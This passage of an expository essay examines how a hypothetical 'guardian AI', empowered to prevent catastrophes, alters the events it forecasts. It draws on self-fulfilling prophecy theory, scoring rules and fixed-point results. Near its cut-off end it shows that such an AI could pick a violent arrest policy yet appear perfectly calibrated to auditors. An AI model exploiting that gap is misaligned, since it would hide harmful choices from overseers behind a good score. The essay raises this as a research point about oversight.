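# Forecasts that a guardian AI confirms or defeats by acting on them

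## What a guardian AI is and how its forecasts differ from a weather forecast

A guardian AI is a proposed AI that would forecast catastrophes, such as an attack with an engineered virus or the launch of a dangerous rival AI, and would have the authority to stop them. People would still control taxes, schools and most laws. Nobody has built one. Its forecasts would be hard to judge for a reason that has little to do with its intelligence: a guardian changes the events it forecasts. Its warning can deter the attackers, and its crackdown can turn a harmless group violent. It is then unclear what it means for the forecast to have been right.

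### The proposals

The idea of a guardian AI goes back at least to Yudkowsky's (2001) *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a design study for a benevolent AI. It gives the name "Sysop Scenario" to one future that might follow if the design worked. A sysop, or system operator, runs a shared computer system. The study elsewhere mentions a superintelligent AI acting as an "operating system" for all the matter in a solar system. An operating system decides which program may touch which part of the machine, and the AI would control physical acts in a similar way. Yudkowsky also saw that such a powerful system would have to settle whether to use its power and how much of the future to decide. One modest answer is a guardian AI, which would block catastrophes and decide as little else as possible.

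In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) specifies a guardian AI more fully. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people (by "somewhat" he means the gap between humans and apes), connected to worldwide surveillance, and in control of a very large number of robots. It would restrain dangerous technology for up to 200 years and then hand over to a more intelligent successor. He argues that technology keeps lowering the money, education and intelligence a person needs to do great damage, while regulators stay slow. He doesn't much like this conclusion, and compares the nanny to government, which he finds somewhat offensive but necessary. Goertzel (2012) put the case to philosophers in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?*, where the "Singularity" is the point at which AI far beyond the human level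 transforms the world.

Goertzel's nanny has more duties than a guardian AI, since it would also work to abolish disease and scarcity. Its protective duties alone require a lot of forecasting. The nanny picks the actions it calculates will best serve its goals, so it has to predict what would follow from each option. It must stop certain technologies before they exist. It is also strongly inhibited from doing things that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew in advance, so it must predict how people would react to its own actions.

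According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that making a nanny AI safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI, meaning an AI whose goals reliably stay good for people. If so, the nanny AI loses its main attraction, that it would be easier to build. Goertzel thinks the really difficult problem is keeping an AI's goals fixed while it rewrites itself into something vastly smarter, and his nanny AI has a built-in inhibition against rewriting itself in that way. This disagreement hardly matters for forecasting, because even a guardian with flawless goals would alter what it predicts.

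The third proposal is about a capacity more than a machine. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) is concerned with "black balls", technologies that by default would devastate any civilization that discovered them. Bostrom identifies two gaps that leave humanity exposed: states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out highly illegal acts, and the world cannot reliably solve its worst coordination problems when national interests push countries to defect. Protection against black balls in general would require closing both gaps, and he concludes that there is a *pro tanto* reason (one that other reasons may outweigh) to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing. A guardian AI's work is a form of preventive policing. An officer who arrests someone to prevent a crime is acting on a forecast, and if the arrest succeeds, there is no crime to compare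 the forecast with.

### How well AI systems forecast now

AI systems now forecast world events about as well as the best people do. ForecastBench is a running test on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, scored so that always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect forecasts earn 100. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that the October scores were 68.8 for the best specialized AI systems and 68.9 for the typical "superforecaster", a person with a record of unusual accuracy. The forecasting company Good Judgment objects, in *Not So Fast*, that the human scores date from 2024 and come from people working largely alone. That objection is fair, but it does not apply to the forecasting platform Metaculus, where professionals and AI systems competed in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported in December that the professionals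 finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, a gap that chance could easily explain, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

These results are for plain questions of the form "will this happen?", but a guardian also needs answers to "will this happen if we do that?" Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse. The experts he spoke to in November expected gradual improvement but still ranked AI systems behind top superforecasters on these questions.

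### Weather forecasts and guardian forecasts

Suppose a meteorologist announces a 70% chance of rain. People take umbrellas and a school moves its sports day indoors, but neither the announcement nor these reactions affect whether it rains. The chance of rain is the same before and after the forecast, so anyone can check the meteorologist's record by comparing the forecasts with the weather that follows.

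Much of the testing of AI forecasters also uses forecasts that are unlikely to affect what they predict. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, some ForecastBench questions come from ACLED, a database of armed conflict, which is close to a guardian's subject matter. But a bot's forecast of next month's violence goes to a leaderboard that the militias involved have no particular reason to read.

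A *performative forecast* is one whose announcement or use changes the probability of the event it describes. Whether a forecast is performative depends on the event and what people can do about it. A forecast of a hurricane's path doesn't change the path, but a forecast of its death toll may lead people to evacuate and so lower the toll. A meteorologist who owned cloud-seeding planes and sent them up based on the forecast would be in much the same position as a guardian AI. Nearly everything a guardian forecasts about human enemies will be performative, because they can read the forecasts and the guardian can act on them.

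Those are two separate routes from the forecast to the event.

On the *announcement route*, people react to what they hear. Suppose the guardian publishes a warning that a certain group will probably attack. The group, now aware that somebody is watching, may call off the attack or bring it forward. The likely target may close for the week. Neighbors may start treating the group's members as terrorists, which may in turn affect the members. A forecaster with a website and a good reputation could have the same effects without any other powers. Harford remarks that people often make predictions to shape the future.

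On the *action route*, the guardian itself acts on the forecast, for example by freezing the group's accounts, blocking a delivery of laboratory equipment or sending the police. These actions work just as well if nobody outside the guardian sees the forecast.

The announcement and action routes need different remedies. Keeping a forecast secret prevents people from reacting to it, but the guardian can still act on it. If the guardian loses its powers instead, people can still react to what it publishes. Goertzel's nanny would work mainly by action, since his test of what people would oppose *if* they knew in advance makes sense only if they often would not know. The two routes can also combine. If the group has learned how high a forecast must be before the guardian acts, it can expect a raid when a number above that level is published.

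### Grading a probability

A *probability forecast* gives a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. One outcome can hardly show that such a forecast is wrong, because a 60% chance of attack is compatible with both an attack and no attack. Many forecasts together can be checked for *calibration*, which is good if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, about 60% of the events given a 60% chance should happen.

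A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still not be useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Forecasters therefore also score each forecast by how close it came to the outcome. The most common measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 0.6 scores 0.16 if the attack comes and 0.36 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 every time. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench's 0-to-100 scale is a version of this score adjusted for question difficulty.

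The Brier score is popular because it makes honesty pay. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an attack is 0.6. Stating 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Exaggerating to 0.9, perhaps to get the attention of a minister, gives 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse. More generally, someone who believes *p* and states *q* expects to score

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

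The first part is a penalty for stating something other than one's belief, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The second part is the uncertainty of the event itself, which the forecaster cannot change. Stating one's true belief therefore earns the best expected grade, and a grading method with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

But the argument assumes that *p* stays fixed while the forecaster chooses *q*. This is true for rain, but for a guardian, a different *q* may lead to different arrests and so a different *p*, which means the forecaster can influence the second part of the formula. The guarantee of honesty therefore covers only forecasts that do not affect the event.

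Routine corrections to a forecaster rely on the same assumption. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of analyses by Metaculus, describes adjusting bots' probabilities after the fact with a formula fitted to the outcomes of earlier questions. The adjustment takes little effort and slightly improved the bots' Brier scores, by 0.016, on yes-or-no questions. For a guardian, the formula would be fitted to outcomes that the guardian had already altered.

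### Two meanings of "the probability of an attack"

For example, the guardian might be watching a group that will attack with probability 0.6 if left alone. If the guardian acts, say by arresting the organizers, the probability falls to 0.1.

An outside observer who doesn't know what the guardian will do, and puts the chance of action at 0.8, should put the probability of an attack at 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. A commuter deciding whether to take the train needs this overall probability. The minister deciding whether to authorize the arrests needs the probability of an attack if the guardian does nothing, 0.6, and the probability if it acts, 0.1. A set of probabilities like this, one for each action the guardian might take, is a *conditional forecast*. The 0.6 has to be the probability that this group, in its present state, would attack if left alone. The share of attacks among all the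 groups the guardian has left alone in the past is no substitute, because those will mostly be groups it thought harmless.

Ordinary speech doesn't distinguish between the two meanings. "There is a 60% chance that they will attack, so we must arrest them" is a sensible thing to say, but the 60% is the chance of an attack if we do nothing. Once the speaker has firmly decided on the arrests, it is no longer the chance that an attack will actually happen. Meteorologists can ignore the distinction because usually nobody is about to do anything that would affect the rain.

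Suppose the guardian issues a single number as its forecast of an attack, and its rule is to act whenever that number exceeds 0.5. For simplicity, suppose also that the group never hears the forecast, so the forecast can affect the outcome only through the guardian's action. The guardian knows the 0.6 and the 0.1 exactly, knows its own rule, and aims only to forecast truthfully, so any trouble it gets into will not come from ignorance or bad faith.

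An official asks a guardian AI for a single, unconditional probability of an attack. The guardian has all the facts, but any number it announces will differ from the chance of attack that results from announcing it. What should it announce?

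## Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions defined

Any forecast the guardian announces will make the attack more or less likely. Sociologists and philosophers wrote about such predictions decades before anyone proposed a guardian AI. They disagree about which ones to call self-fulfilling or self-defeating, and some of the best-known definitions would exclude much of what a guardian does.

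### Merton's bank

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) tells a parable about a bank that fails because people expect it to. The Last National Bank is financially sound in 1932, but one Wednesday factory workers line up to withdraw their money because they have heard that it is insolvent. More depositors join the line, and the rumor soon comes true because no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once.

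The American sociologist Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy". He defined it as a "false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a new way, which makes the false idea come true. Nobody has to issue a formal prediction for this to happen. For example, a student who is sure of failing may worry instead of studying, and then fail.

The bank would have survived for years without the rumor, yet whoever spread it can point to the collapse as proof. Merton called the result a "reign of error", and his main example was racism. White unionists barred Black workers from their unions for being strikebreakers, and the excluded workers often had little choice but to take jobs during strikes. As evidence that the exclusion came first, Merton noted that Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where the unions began to admit Black members.

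Merton's requirement that the belief be false at first fits numerical forecasts poorly. Suppose a group has a 0.6 chance of attacking, the guardian says so, and the crackdown that follows raises the chance to 0.9. Nobody believed anything false at the outset, so Merton's definition does not apply, even though the forecast made an attack more likely. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, describes another difficulty. When police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, there may be no good answer to whether the crowd was violent before the police arrived. Biggs instead asks what would have happened if the police had held back, and he allows the initial belief to be "false or arbitrary".

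The main case for a guardian AI is the opposite one, in which the reaction to a prophecy prevents what it predicted. Merton called this the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote.

### Oedipus, wheat and stock options

The philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", whether it helps cause the event or prevent it. In the Greek myth, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father, so his father abandons him as a baby. Oedipus survives, but because he was abandoned, he grows up not knowing who his parents are, and he kills a stranger on the road who turns out to be his father.

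Merton thought such effects occurred only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. Popper recalls in *Unended Quest* that he once thought something similar but changed his mind because expectations often help bring about what is expected in biology too. Popper's term covers any influence, whatever its route and whether or not anyone notices it.

Another philosopher, Roger Buck, tried to be stricter in a 1963 paper on "reflexive predictions". His example, which Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, quotes, is an economist who foresees a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. The farmers believe him and put their land to other uses, so the glut never comes. Buck calls a prediction reflexive if it meets four conditions:

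1. It would have had a different truth value if it had stayed private instead of becoming public, or the other way around.
2. Its being public (or private) was necessary for people to hold the beliefs that mattered.
3. People believed it and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it.
4. Something about its publication or the effects was abnormal, or at least surprised somebody involved.

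Grünbaum (1963), in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*, thought the distinction between normal and abnormal conditions perceptive and sound. It would have an odd consequence for a guardian. Once everyone was used to warnings scaring attackers off, the warnings would no longer count as reflexive, even though they prevented as many attacks as before. Buck's definition also depends on who hears the prediction, so it covers only predictions that affect events by being announced. If a guardian tells nobody its prediction and freezes the group's accounts, the prediction is not reflexive in Buck's sense.

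The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied theories that people use, whether or not they believe them. His 2006 book *An Engine, Not a Camera* is largely about a formula for pricing options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell shares later at a fixed price. When an options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, prices there often differed noticeably from the formula's. Traders began to carry sheets of the formula's prices onto the floor to find options that were too cheap or too expensive by that standard. Their trades on these differences moved the market closer to the formula. MacKenzie uses the term "Barnesian performativity", after the sociologist Barry Barnes, for cases where using a theory makes the world more like the theory.

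MacKenzie calls the reverse "counterperformativity". His example is the stock market crash of October 1987. Some large investors were protecting themselves with a technique, based on the same mathematics, that involved selling as prices fell. Their selling may have deepened the crash, and option prices did not fit the formula nearly as well afterwards. MacKenzie's terms suit the action route, but they are for models that many people use repeatedly, so they don't easily fit a single warning about a single group.

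### A definition that covers secret forecasts

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, define a self-fulfilling prophecy by four elements. Someone must treat the prediction as credible, perhaps only because no other was available. Someone must *employ* it, which means relying on it for a further action or calculation. The subject of the prediction must be sensitive to that use. Finally, the use must bring about the predicted outcome through its effect on the subject. The definition covers both publishing a forecast and making an arrest because of it, since each is a way of employing the forecast.

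A prediction can also be self-fulfilling when only the measurement changes. If the police send more officers to a predicted crime hotspot, they may record more crime there even though people behave exactly as before. A guardian AI could raise the number of recorded "extremist incidents" in the same way, by telling an agency where to look for them.

King and Mertens allow a self-fulfilling prediction to be true from the start. For example, a teacher expects a student to do well and sets harder work, and the student does well because of it, but would have found another motivation and done well anyway. They call this an *operative* prophecy and compare it to a careless bonfire that burns down a forest just before lightning would have, where the bonfire is still the cause of the fire. If the outcome would not have happened without the prediction, they call the prophecy *transformative*.

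The remaining forecasts only change the odds. In *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, Kopec (2011) imagines an election in which Smith is nine votes ahead and ten undecided voters will toss coins. Smith has a better than 99.9% chance of winning. Then an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had meant to stay at home vote for Jones, who now has a better than 99.9% chance. Jones could still lose if all ten coins favor Smith, so a definition that requires certainty would exclude this clear case. Kopec calls a prediction *weakly reflexive* if spreading it changes the probability of the event. The term "performative forecast" extends this idea to include forecasts that the forecaster acts on in secret.

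A *self-fulfilling forecast* is one that helps make itself true, and a *self-defeating forecast* is one that helps make itself false. A guardian's forecast that an attack is likely is self-fulfilling if it raises the chance of an attack and self-defeating if it lowers that chance. The reverse holds for a forecast that an attack is unlikely. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* gives a medical example in which a prediction that a pneumonia patient is at low risk can defeat itself by misleading the staff who decide how urgently patients need care.

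Some writers prefer narrower definitions. Harel counts only the reactions of agents who believe the prediction. This excludes a scholar who predicts how many articles a certain type of journal will publish, and is right only because the article containing the prediction appears in one of those journals. Harel calls a theory self-defeating if its predictions of, say, the wheat price were true at one time and false later because people had come to believe them, so he doesn't have to ask what would have happened otherwise. Scientists can observe such a change with wheat prices, but a guardian would often have no earlier period to compare with, since many of the catastrophes it is supposed to prevent would be the first of their kind.

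Biggs's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think the belief merely reflected the facts. British drivers keep to the left because they expect others to, but they all know this, so the definition excludes their case. It would also exclude a guardian that understood its own effects perfectly and explained them to everybody, though that guardian would still have to decide what number to announce.

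### A warning that works

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected about 550,000 Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by January 20, 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. By that date the two countries had reported fewer than 20,000, and all of West Africa reported about 28,600 over the entire epidemic. As a prediction of what would happen, the lower figure was nearly thirty times too high.

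But the CDC's forecast was conditional on no additional interventions and no change in people's behavior. The CDC also estimated that the epidemic would be almost over by the same date if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other places where they were unlikely to infect anyone. Foreign governments sent money and staff, and many communities changed the way they buried their dead, so the condition for 1.4 million cases was not met. A warning that prevents the outcome it describes is a failed forecast only if the forecaster stated it without its condition. "There will be 1.4 million cases" is false, but the actual count does not refute "There will be 1.4 million cases if nothing changes."

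The actual count does not confirm the conditional claim either. Cases in Liberia were falling before most of the American-built treatment units opened, and people seldom carry on as before during an epidemic, so 1.4 million may have been far too high even if no more help had come. It is also unclear whether the projection was self-defeating, because that would require it to have helped cause the response. President Obama announced the main American deployment about a week before the CDC published the figure, though officials may have seen it earlier. Testing a conditional forecast requires evidence about what happens when nobody acts. The forecaster also has to state the condition from the start, because adding "unless somebody does something" afterwards could excuse any false alarm.

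In the Book of Jonah, Jonah announces that Nineveh will be overthrown in forty days and mentions no way to prevent it. The people fast, the king puts on sackcloth, and God spares the city. Jonah, who had expected this all along, is furious. Taken literally, his prophecy was false, and it was self-defeating because the city would not have repented without it. The king seems to have hoped for an unspoken "unless you repent", and the Book of Jeremiah gives that condition as a general rule for nations that God has threatened. Leaving the condition out may well have made the warning more effective. A guardian AI could be tempted to do the same, but its forecast would then be false whenever the warning worked.

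Jonah's message was also partly a threat, because God was going to do the overthrowing. A forecast that doesn't match what happens was mistaken, while a threat that doesn't match just hasn't been carried out, a difference philosophers call "direction of fit". Suppose the guardian controls the power grid and announces that a certain laboratory will lose its electricity on Friday. The guardian is announcing a decision worded as a forecast, and a perfect record on such statements would be evidence only that it controls the grid. A harder case is a guardian that publishes a 90% chance of attack, without believing it, to frighten the neighbors into informing. King and Mertens accept that someone can set off a self-fulfilling prophecy on purpose, but only while others don't know that this is the purpose. In their view, "prediction" is the wrong word once everyone knows that the statement is just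 a means to its outcome.

Philip K. Dick's story "The Minority Report" (1956) separates the definitions more sharply. A police agency called Precrime arrests people for murders that three mutants have foreseen. Its commissioner, John Anderton, concedes that in a sense the prisoners are innocent. Most of the forecasts are self-defeating by the action route, since the police arrive and nobody dies. Then Anderton reads that he himself will kill a man he has never heard of, Leopold Kaplan. The mutants' three reports describe different futures. In the first, Anderton finds out about Kaplan's plot against Precrime and kills him. In the second, he has read the first report and decides not to kill Kaplan. In the third, which comes true, he has read the second report and kills Kaplan to stop him from using it to discredit Precrime.

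Anderton would have killed Kaplan even without any report, so the prediction does not meet Merton's or Buck's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Merton requires the prediction to be false at first, and Buck requires that its reaching Anderton change whether it turns out true. By King and Mertens's definition, it is an operative self-fulfilling prophecy. Their definition fits this case better, because a police chief who commits a murder to vindicate a forecast has surely been influenced by it.

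Forecasts can also come true for unrelated reasons. Suppose the guardian predicts a riot in a square and sends armored police, whose arrival would have started one. An hour before they arrive, a riot breaks out over a football match. King and Mertens call such a prediction "self-securing", because its use guaranteed the outcome without producing it, and they do not count it as self-fulfilling. It does count under a probability definition like Kopec's, because sending the police made a riot more likely. Both definitions are useful, the first for identifying what caused this riot and the second for judging whether the guardian's forecasts tend to cause riots.

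### Mistakes that nobody notices

King and Mertens argue that self-fulfilling predictions are a problem because it is hard to find fault with a prediction that came true. They give the example of police captains who get daily predictions of crime hotspots. Nobody knows that a software bug has made the predictions essentially random. "Captain Deployment" sends extra officers to the hotspots, they record more crime there, and she is pleased with the system. "Captain Rotation" changes which officers patrol the hotspots but not how many, finds no more crime there than elsewhere, and realizes something is wrong. "Captain Avoidance" keeps her officers away from the hotspots to spare them stress, so they record little crime there, and she also has reason to investigate. All the captains received equally bad predictions, but only Captain Deployment has no reason to doubt them, because her own actions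 fulfilled them. She may trust them more next month.

Kopec works out how strongly a fulfilled prediction supports the hypothesis behind it. Three voters, A, B and C, will each toss a coin to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst who thinks that A will vote for X predicts that X will win. If the voters never hear the prediction, X wins with probability 3/4 if the analyst is right about A and 1/4 if not, so a win for X favors the analyst's hypothesis by 3 to 1. If B hears the prediction and decides to vote for X, those probabilities rise to 1 and 1/2, and a win favors the hypothesis by only 2 to 1. If the announcement made X's victory certain whatever A did, the win would be no evidence for the hypothesis. Other reactions can raise the ratio to 4 or lower it below 1, in which case the win counts against the hypothesis. A fulfilled prediction can therefore be stronger or weaker evidence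 for being performative, and judging its strength requires knowing how people reacted.

King and Mertens's other complaint is about accountability. If someone asks the data scientists to justify the extra arrests in a neighborhood, they can reply that they only predicted crime there. The captain can reply that she only prepared for what was coming. Both treat something that their joint work is changing as a fact of nature, which King and Mertens call a "process mistake". Business advice can make this worse, as in a *Harvard Business Review* article they cite that recommends separating the statisticians from the managers who use their results. A guardian would combine forecasting and acting in one system, but its builders and the officials who authorized it could still refer the question to each other.

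One could reply that some self-fulfilling predictions are harmless, or even intended. In a 1968 experiment, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain children, whom they had picked at random, were about to bloom intellectually. Eight months later these children had gained more in IQ than their classmates, although King and Mertens note that a later review cautioned against overstating such effects. The researchers knew what they were doing, and the children were better off. If a guardian's prediction that a ceasefire would last helped it to last, the guardian might deserve similar credit.

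King and Mertens grant that some cases are intended and that others involve no process mistake. In one of their examples, doctors use a test to predict that a patient in a coma will do badly and withdraw life support for that reason, and the patient dies. Everyone understands what is happening, but the death cannot show whether the test was right. BMJ's *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter* (2021) adds that this is so even if every such patient would have done badly anyway. The reply therefore doesn't refute the argument about hidden mistakes, because a benign prophecy hides them as well as a harmful one. It weakens the argument about accountability more, because anyone who intended the effect can be questioned about it. Accuracy and harm are also separate matters, since van Amsterdam et al. (2025) found in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that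 even well-calibrated medical models can hurt patients.

King and Mertens worry less about self-defeating predictions than self-fulfilling ones, because self-defeating predictions turn out false, which alerts people to a problem. This warning works for Captain Avoidance, but it would work badly for a guardian, which often could not tell a prevented attack from a false alarm.

Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* that performative systems place new responsibilities on developers, deployers, regulators and policy-makers. They say that researchers on algorithmic fairness have paid much attention to bias and discrimination but little to the ethics of predictions that steer events, and they call for work on how to manage such predictions. At a minimum, people who knowingly deploy a guardian whose forecasts change events could no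 longer defend themselves by saying that it only predicted them. They would have to study those effects before giving it powers, and decide in advance who is responsible for both the forecast and the response. King and Mertens also want some responsible party to consider the whole system, which for a guardian would have to include the people it makes forecasts about.

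## Whether a correct forecast exists once it is acted on

The official wants a single probability of attack, and the guardian will use it to decide whether to make arrests. The economist Oskar Morgenstern addressed a version of this problem in a 1928 thesis, where he argued that theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible. His reason, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction*, was that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome.

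Correcting a published forecast to allow for people's reaction may not make it accurate, because people will react to the corrected forecast too. Morgenstern illustrated this kind of circle with Sherlock Holmes, who is fleeing from Moriarty by train. Moriarty will try to catch him at Dover, so Holmes should get off at a station on the way. Moriarty can work that out as well, which makes Dover the better choice again, and so on. The guardian is in the same position. If it announces a 0.6 chance of attack, it makes arrests and the chance falls to 0.1. If it then corrects the forecast to 0.1, it makes no arrests and the chance returns to 0.6.

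### Why a smooth response always has a correct forecast

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public prediction can come true even when people react to it, so Morgenstern had been too pessimistic. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, and Simon studied elections, where a published forecast may draw voters to the leader (a bandwagon effect) or to the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect).

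The *response function*, R, gives the actual probability of an event for each forecast the forecaster might issue. If announcing 0.6 leads to a 0.1 chance of attack, then R(0.6) = 0.1. A *correct forecast* equals the probability it leads to, so R(*p*) = *p*. Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) defines correctness the same way. The 1954 result is that at least one correct forecast exists if R is continuous, meaning its graph has no jumps.

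The proof needs only a drawing. Take a square, with the forecast running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the resulting probability running from 0 to 1 up the side. Draw the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, where the forecast and the result are equal. The graph of R starts somewhere on the left edge, and since no probability is below 0, it starts on the diagonal or above it. It ends somewhere on the right edge, and since no probability is above 1, it ends on the diagonal or below it. Nobody can draw a line from the one point to the other, without lifting the pencil, unless the line touches the diagonal on the way. The forecast at that point is correct. (If the forecast consists of several numbers, such as a probability for each of five cities, the proof needs a deeper result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.)

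Suppose the guardian dropped its threshold and instead made arrests at random, with a probability equal to its forecast *p*. The chance of attack would then be R(*p*) = 0.6 − 0.5*p*, and the correct forecast would be 0.4. With that forecast, the guardian would make arrests 40% of the time, and the chance of attack would be 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.4.

The theorem does not guarantee that a forecaster who keeps correcting the forecast will eventually catch up with the public. Grunberg and Modigliani complained in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that Roger Buck had read it as if it did. In the lottery example, repeated correction happens to work, moving the forecast from 0.6 to 0.3, 0.45 and 0.375, and closer and closer to 0.4. But if a group is certain to attack if left alone and certain not to if arrested, the response is 1 − *p*. The correct forecast is then 0.5, but a forecaster who starts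 at 0.6 will alternate between 0.4 and 0.6 forever. Machine learning engineers who repeatedly retrain a model on the data it has influenced can have a similar problem. Correction is sure to work if any change in the forecast changes the result by at most some fixed fraction of that amount, and in that case, as *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) notes, there is only one correct forecast.

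Otherwise the forecaster has to solve the equation, which requires knowing the response function R. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this is a lot to know, including how far people will believe the forecast, because R depends on how much they believe it. A correct forecast may therefore exist without anyone finding it. Grunberg and Modigliani nevertheless concluded that the main difficulty in predicting society lies in private prediction, which nobody hears and which changes nothing. That seems too optimistic for a guardian, which would have to know how its enemies would react to numbers it has never published.

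Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist in otherwise well-behaved model economies unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### The running example has no correct forecast

The guardian in the running example makes arrests only if its forecast exceeds 0.5. Any forecast up to 0.5 is too low, because it leads to no arrests and a 0.6 chance of attack. Any forecast above 0.5 is too high, because it leads to arrests and a 0.1 chance. So no forecast is correct. Even the outside observer's 0.2 would be wrong if the guardian announced it, because the chance would then be 0.6.

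The graph stays at 0.6 until halfway across, then drops to 0.1, and the diagonal passes through the gap.

In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, the cosmologist John Barrow argued that this kind of problem defeated Simon's argument, because Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete systems such as choices. The problem matters little in a large election. Each vote is a discrete choice, but one voter among a million moves the result by a millionth, so if only a few voters react to any small change in the forecast, some forecast will be very nearly correct. The problem matters more for the guardian, whose single choice moves the probability by 0.5.

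The guardian can make a correct forecast possible by randomizing its action when its forecast is exactly 0.5. If it then acts with probability 0.2, the chance of attack is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.5, so the forecast is correct. Vovk (2007) uses a related idea in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, which treats forecasting as a game against a sceptic. Randomness turns any abrupt reactions by the sceptic into continuous ones.

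To make its forecast correct, the guardian leaves four groups in five alone, though it knows that each of them has a 0.6 chance of attacking. With a hundred such groups, it could expect 10 attacks if it arrested the organizers of every one. If it uses the coin, it should expect 50, with 2 from the twenty groups it acts against and 48 from the others. Those 40 extra attacks are a lot of harm to accept for a correct forecast.

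The correct forecast also no longer gives useful information about the group. A group with a 0.9 chance of attacking if left alone and a 0.1 chance if arrested would get the same forecast of 0.5. Only the weight of the coin would differ, because the guardian would now have to act half the time.

*Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) gives a reason to think that such compromises lose little. When someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella gets a forecast near their threshold, it hardly matters which choice they make. They could switch gradually from one choice to the other as the forecast rises and lose almost nothing. The forecaster could then stay calibrated, by a standard that treats nearly equal forecasts alike, even if people saw each forecast before acting. This reasoning is persuasive for umbrellas, but carrying one doesn't change the chance of rain, whereas the guardian's action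 changes the chance of attack. A correct forecast of 0.5 is close to the guardian's threshold only because it averages the groups the guardian acts against with those it doesn't. The guardian's choice still matters for each group, because acting cuts the chance of attack from 0.6 to 0.1.

The guardian could also randomize the forecast instead of the action. Suppose it announces 0.5 four times in five and 0.501 once in five, and keeps its original rule, so it still leaves four groups in five alone. The average forecast and the share of cases with an attack are then both almost exactly 0.5. An auditor who treats 0.5 and 0.501 as the same forecast will find good calibration, but one who separates them will find attacks in 60% of the cases forecast at 0.5 and 10% of those forecast at 0.501.

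Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that randomized forecasts can always achieve this sort of calibration, however abruptly people respond. The forecaster does not need to know the response function, because it can learn from the outcomes of its earlier forecasts. This is a much stronger answer to Morgenstern than the one from 1954. But the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so making it ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many. A school system that makes predictions about thousands of pupils can collect that much data, but a guardian against engineered pandemics should not let enough pandemics happen to do the same.

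Perdomo also shows that a calibrated forecaster can still have a large error. In his example, the chance of an event is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is at most 0.5, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who alternates at random between 0.5 and a slightly higher number is calibrated in the sense above, but has an expected squared error of about 0.25, and no fixed forecast does noticeably worse. Always forecasting 0 makes the event almost impossible, always forecasting 1 makes it almost certain, and either way the expected squared error is only 0.01.

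### When two forecasts are both correct

Now take a group that has a 0.2 chance of attacking if left alone and a 0.7 chance if the guardian makes arrests, because arrests would enrage it. The guardian's threshold for making arrests is again 0.5. If it announces 0.2, it does nothing and the chance stays at 0.2, so the forecast is correct. If it announces 0.7, it makes arrests and the chance rises to 0.7, so that forecast is also correct.

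Over a hundred such groups, the guardian could expect 20 attacks with one policy and 70 with the other, and in either case its record would show excellent calibration. An auditor who looked only at whether the forecasts matched the outcomes could not tell the peaceful policy from the violent one. The requirement that a forecast be correct gives the guardian no reason to prefer peace. (Which one it would choose if its builders rewarded it for a good score is a separate question.)

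The two examples fit a simple pattern. With a threshold of 0.5, the chance of attack without action is a correct forecast if it is at most 0.5, and the chance with action is a correct forecast if it is above 0.5. This leaves four kinds of case:

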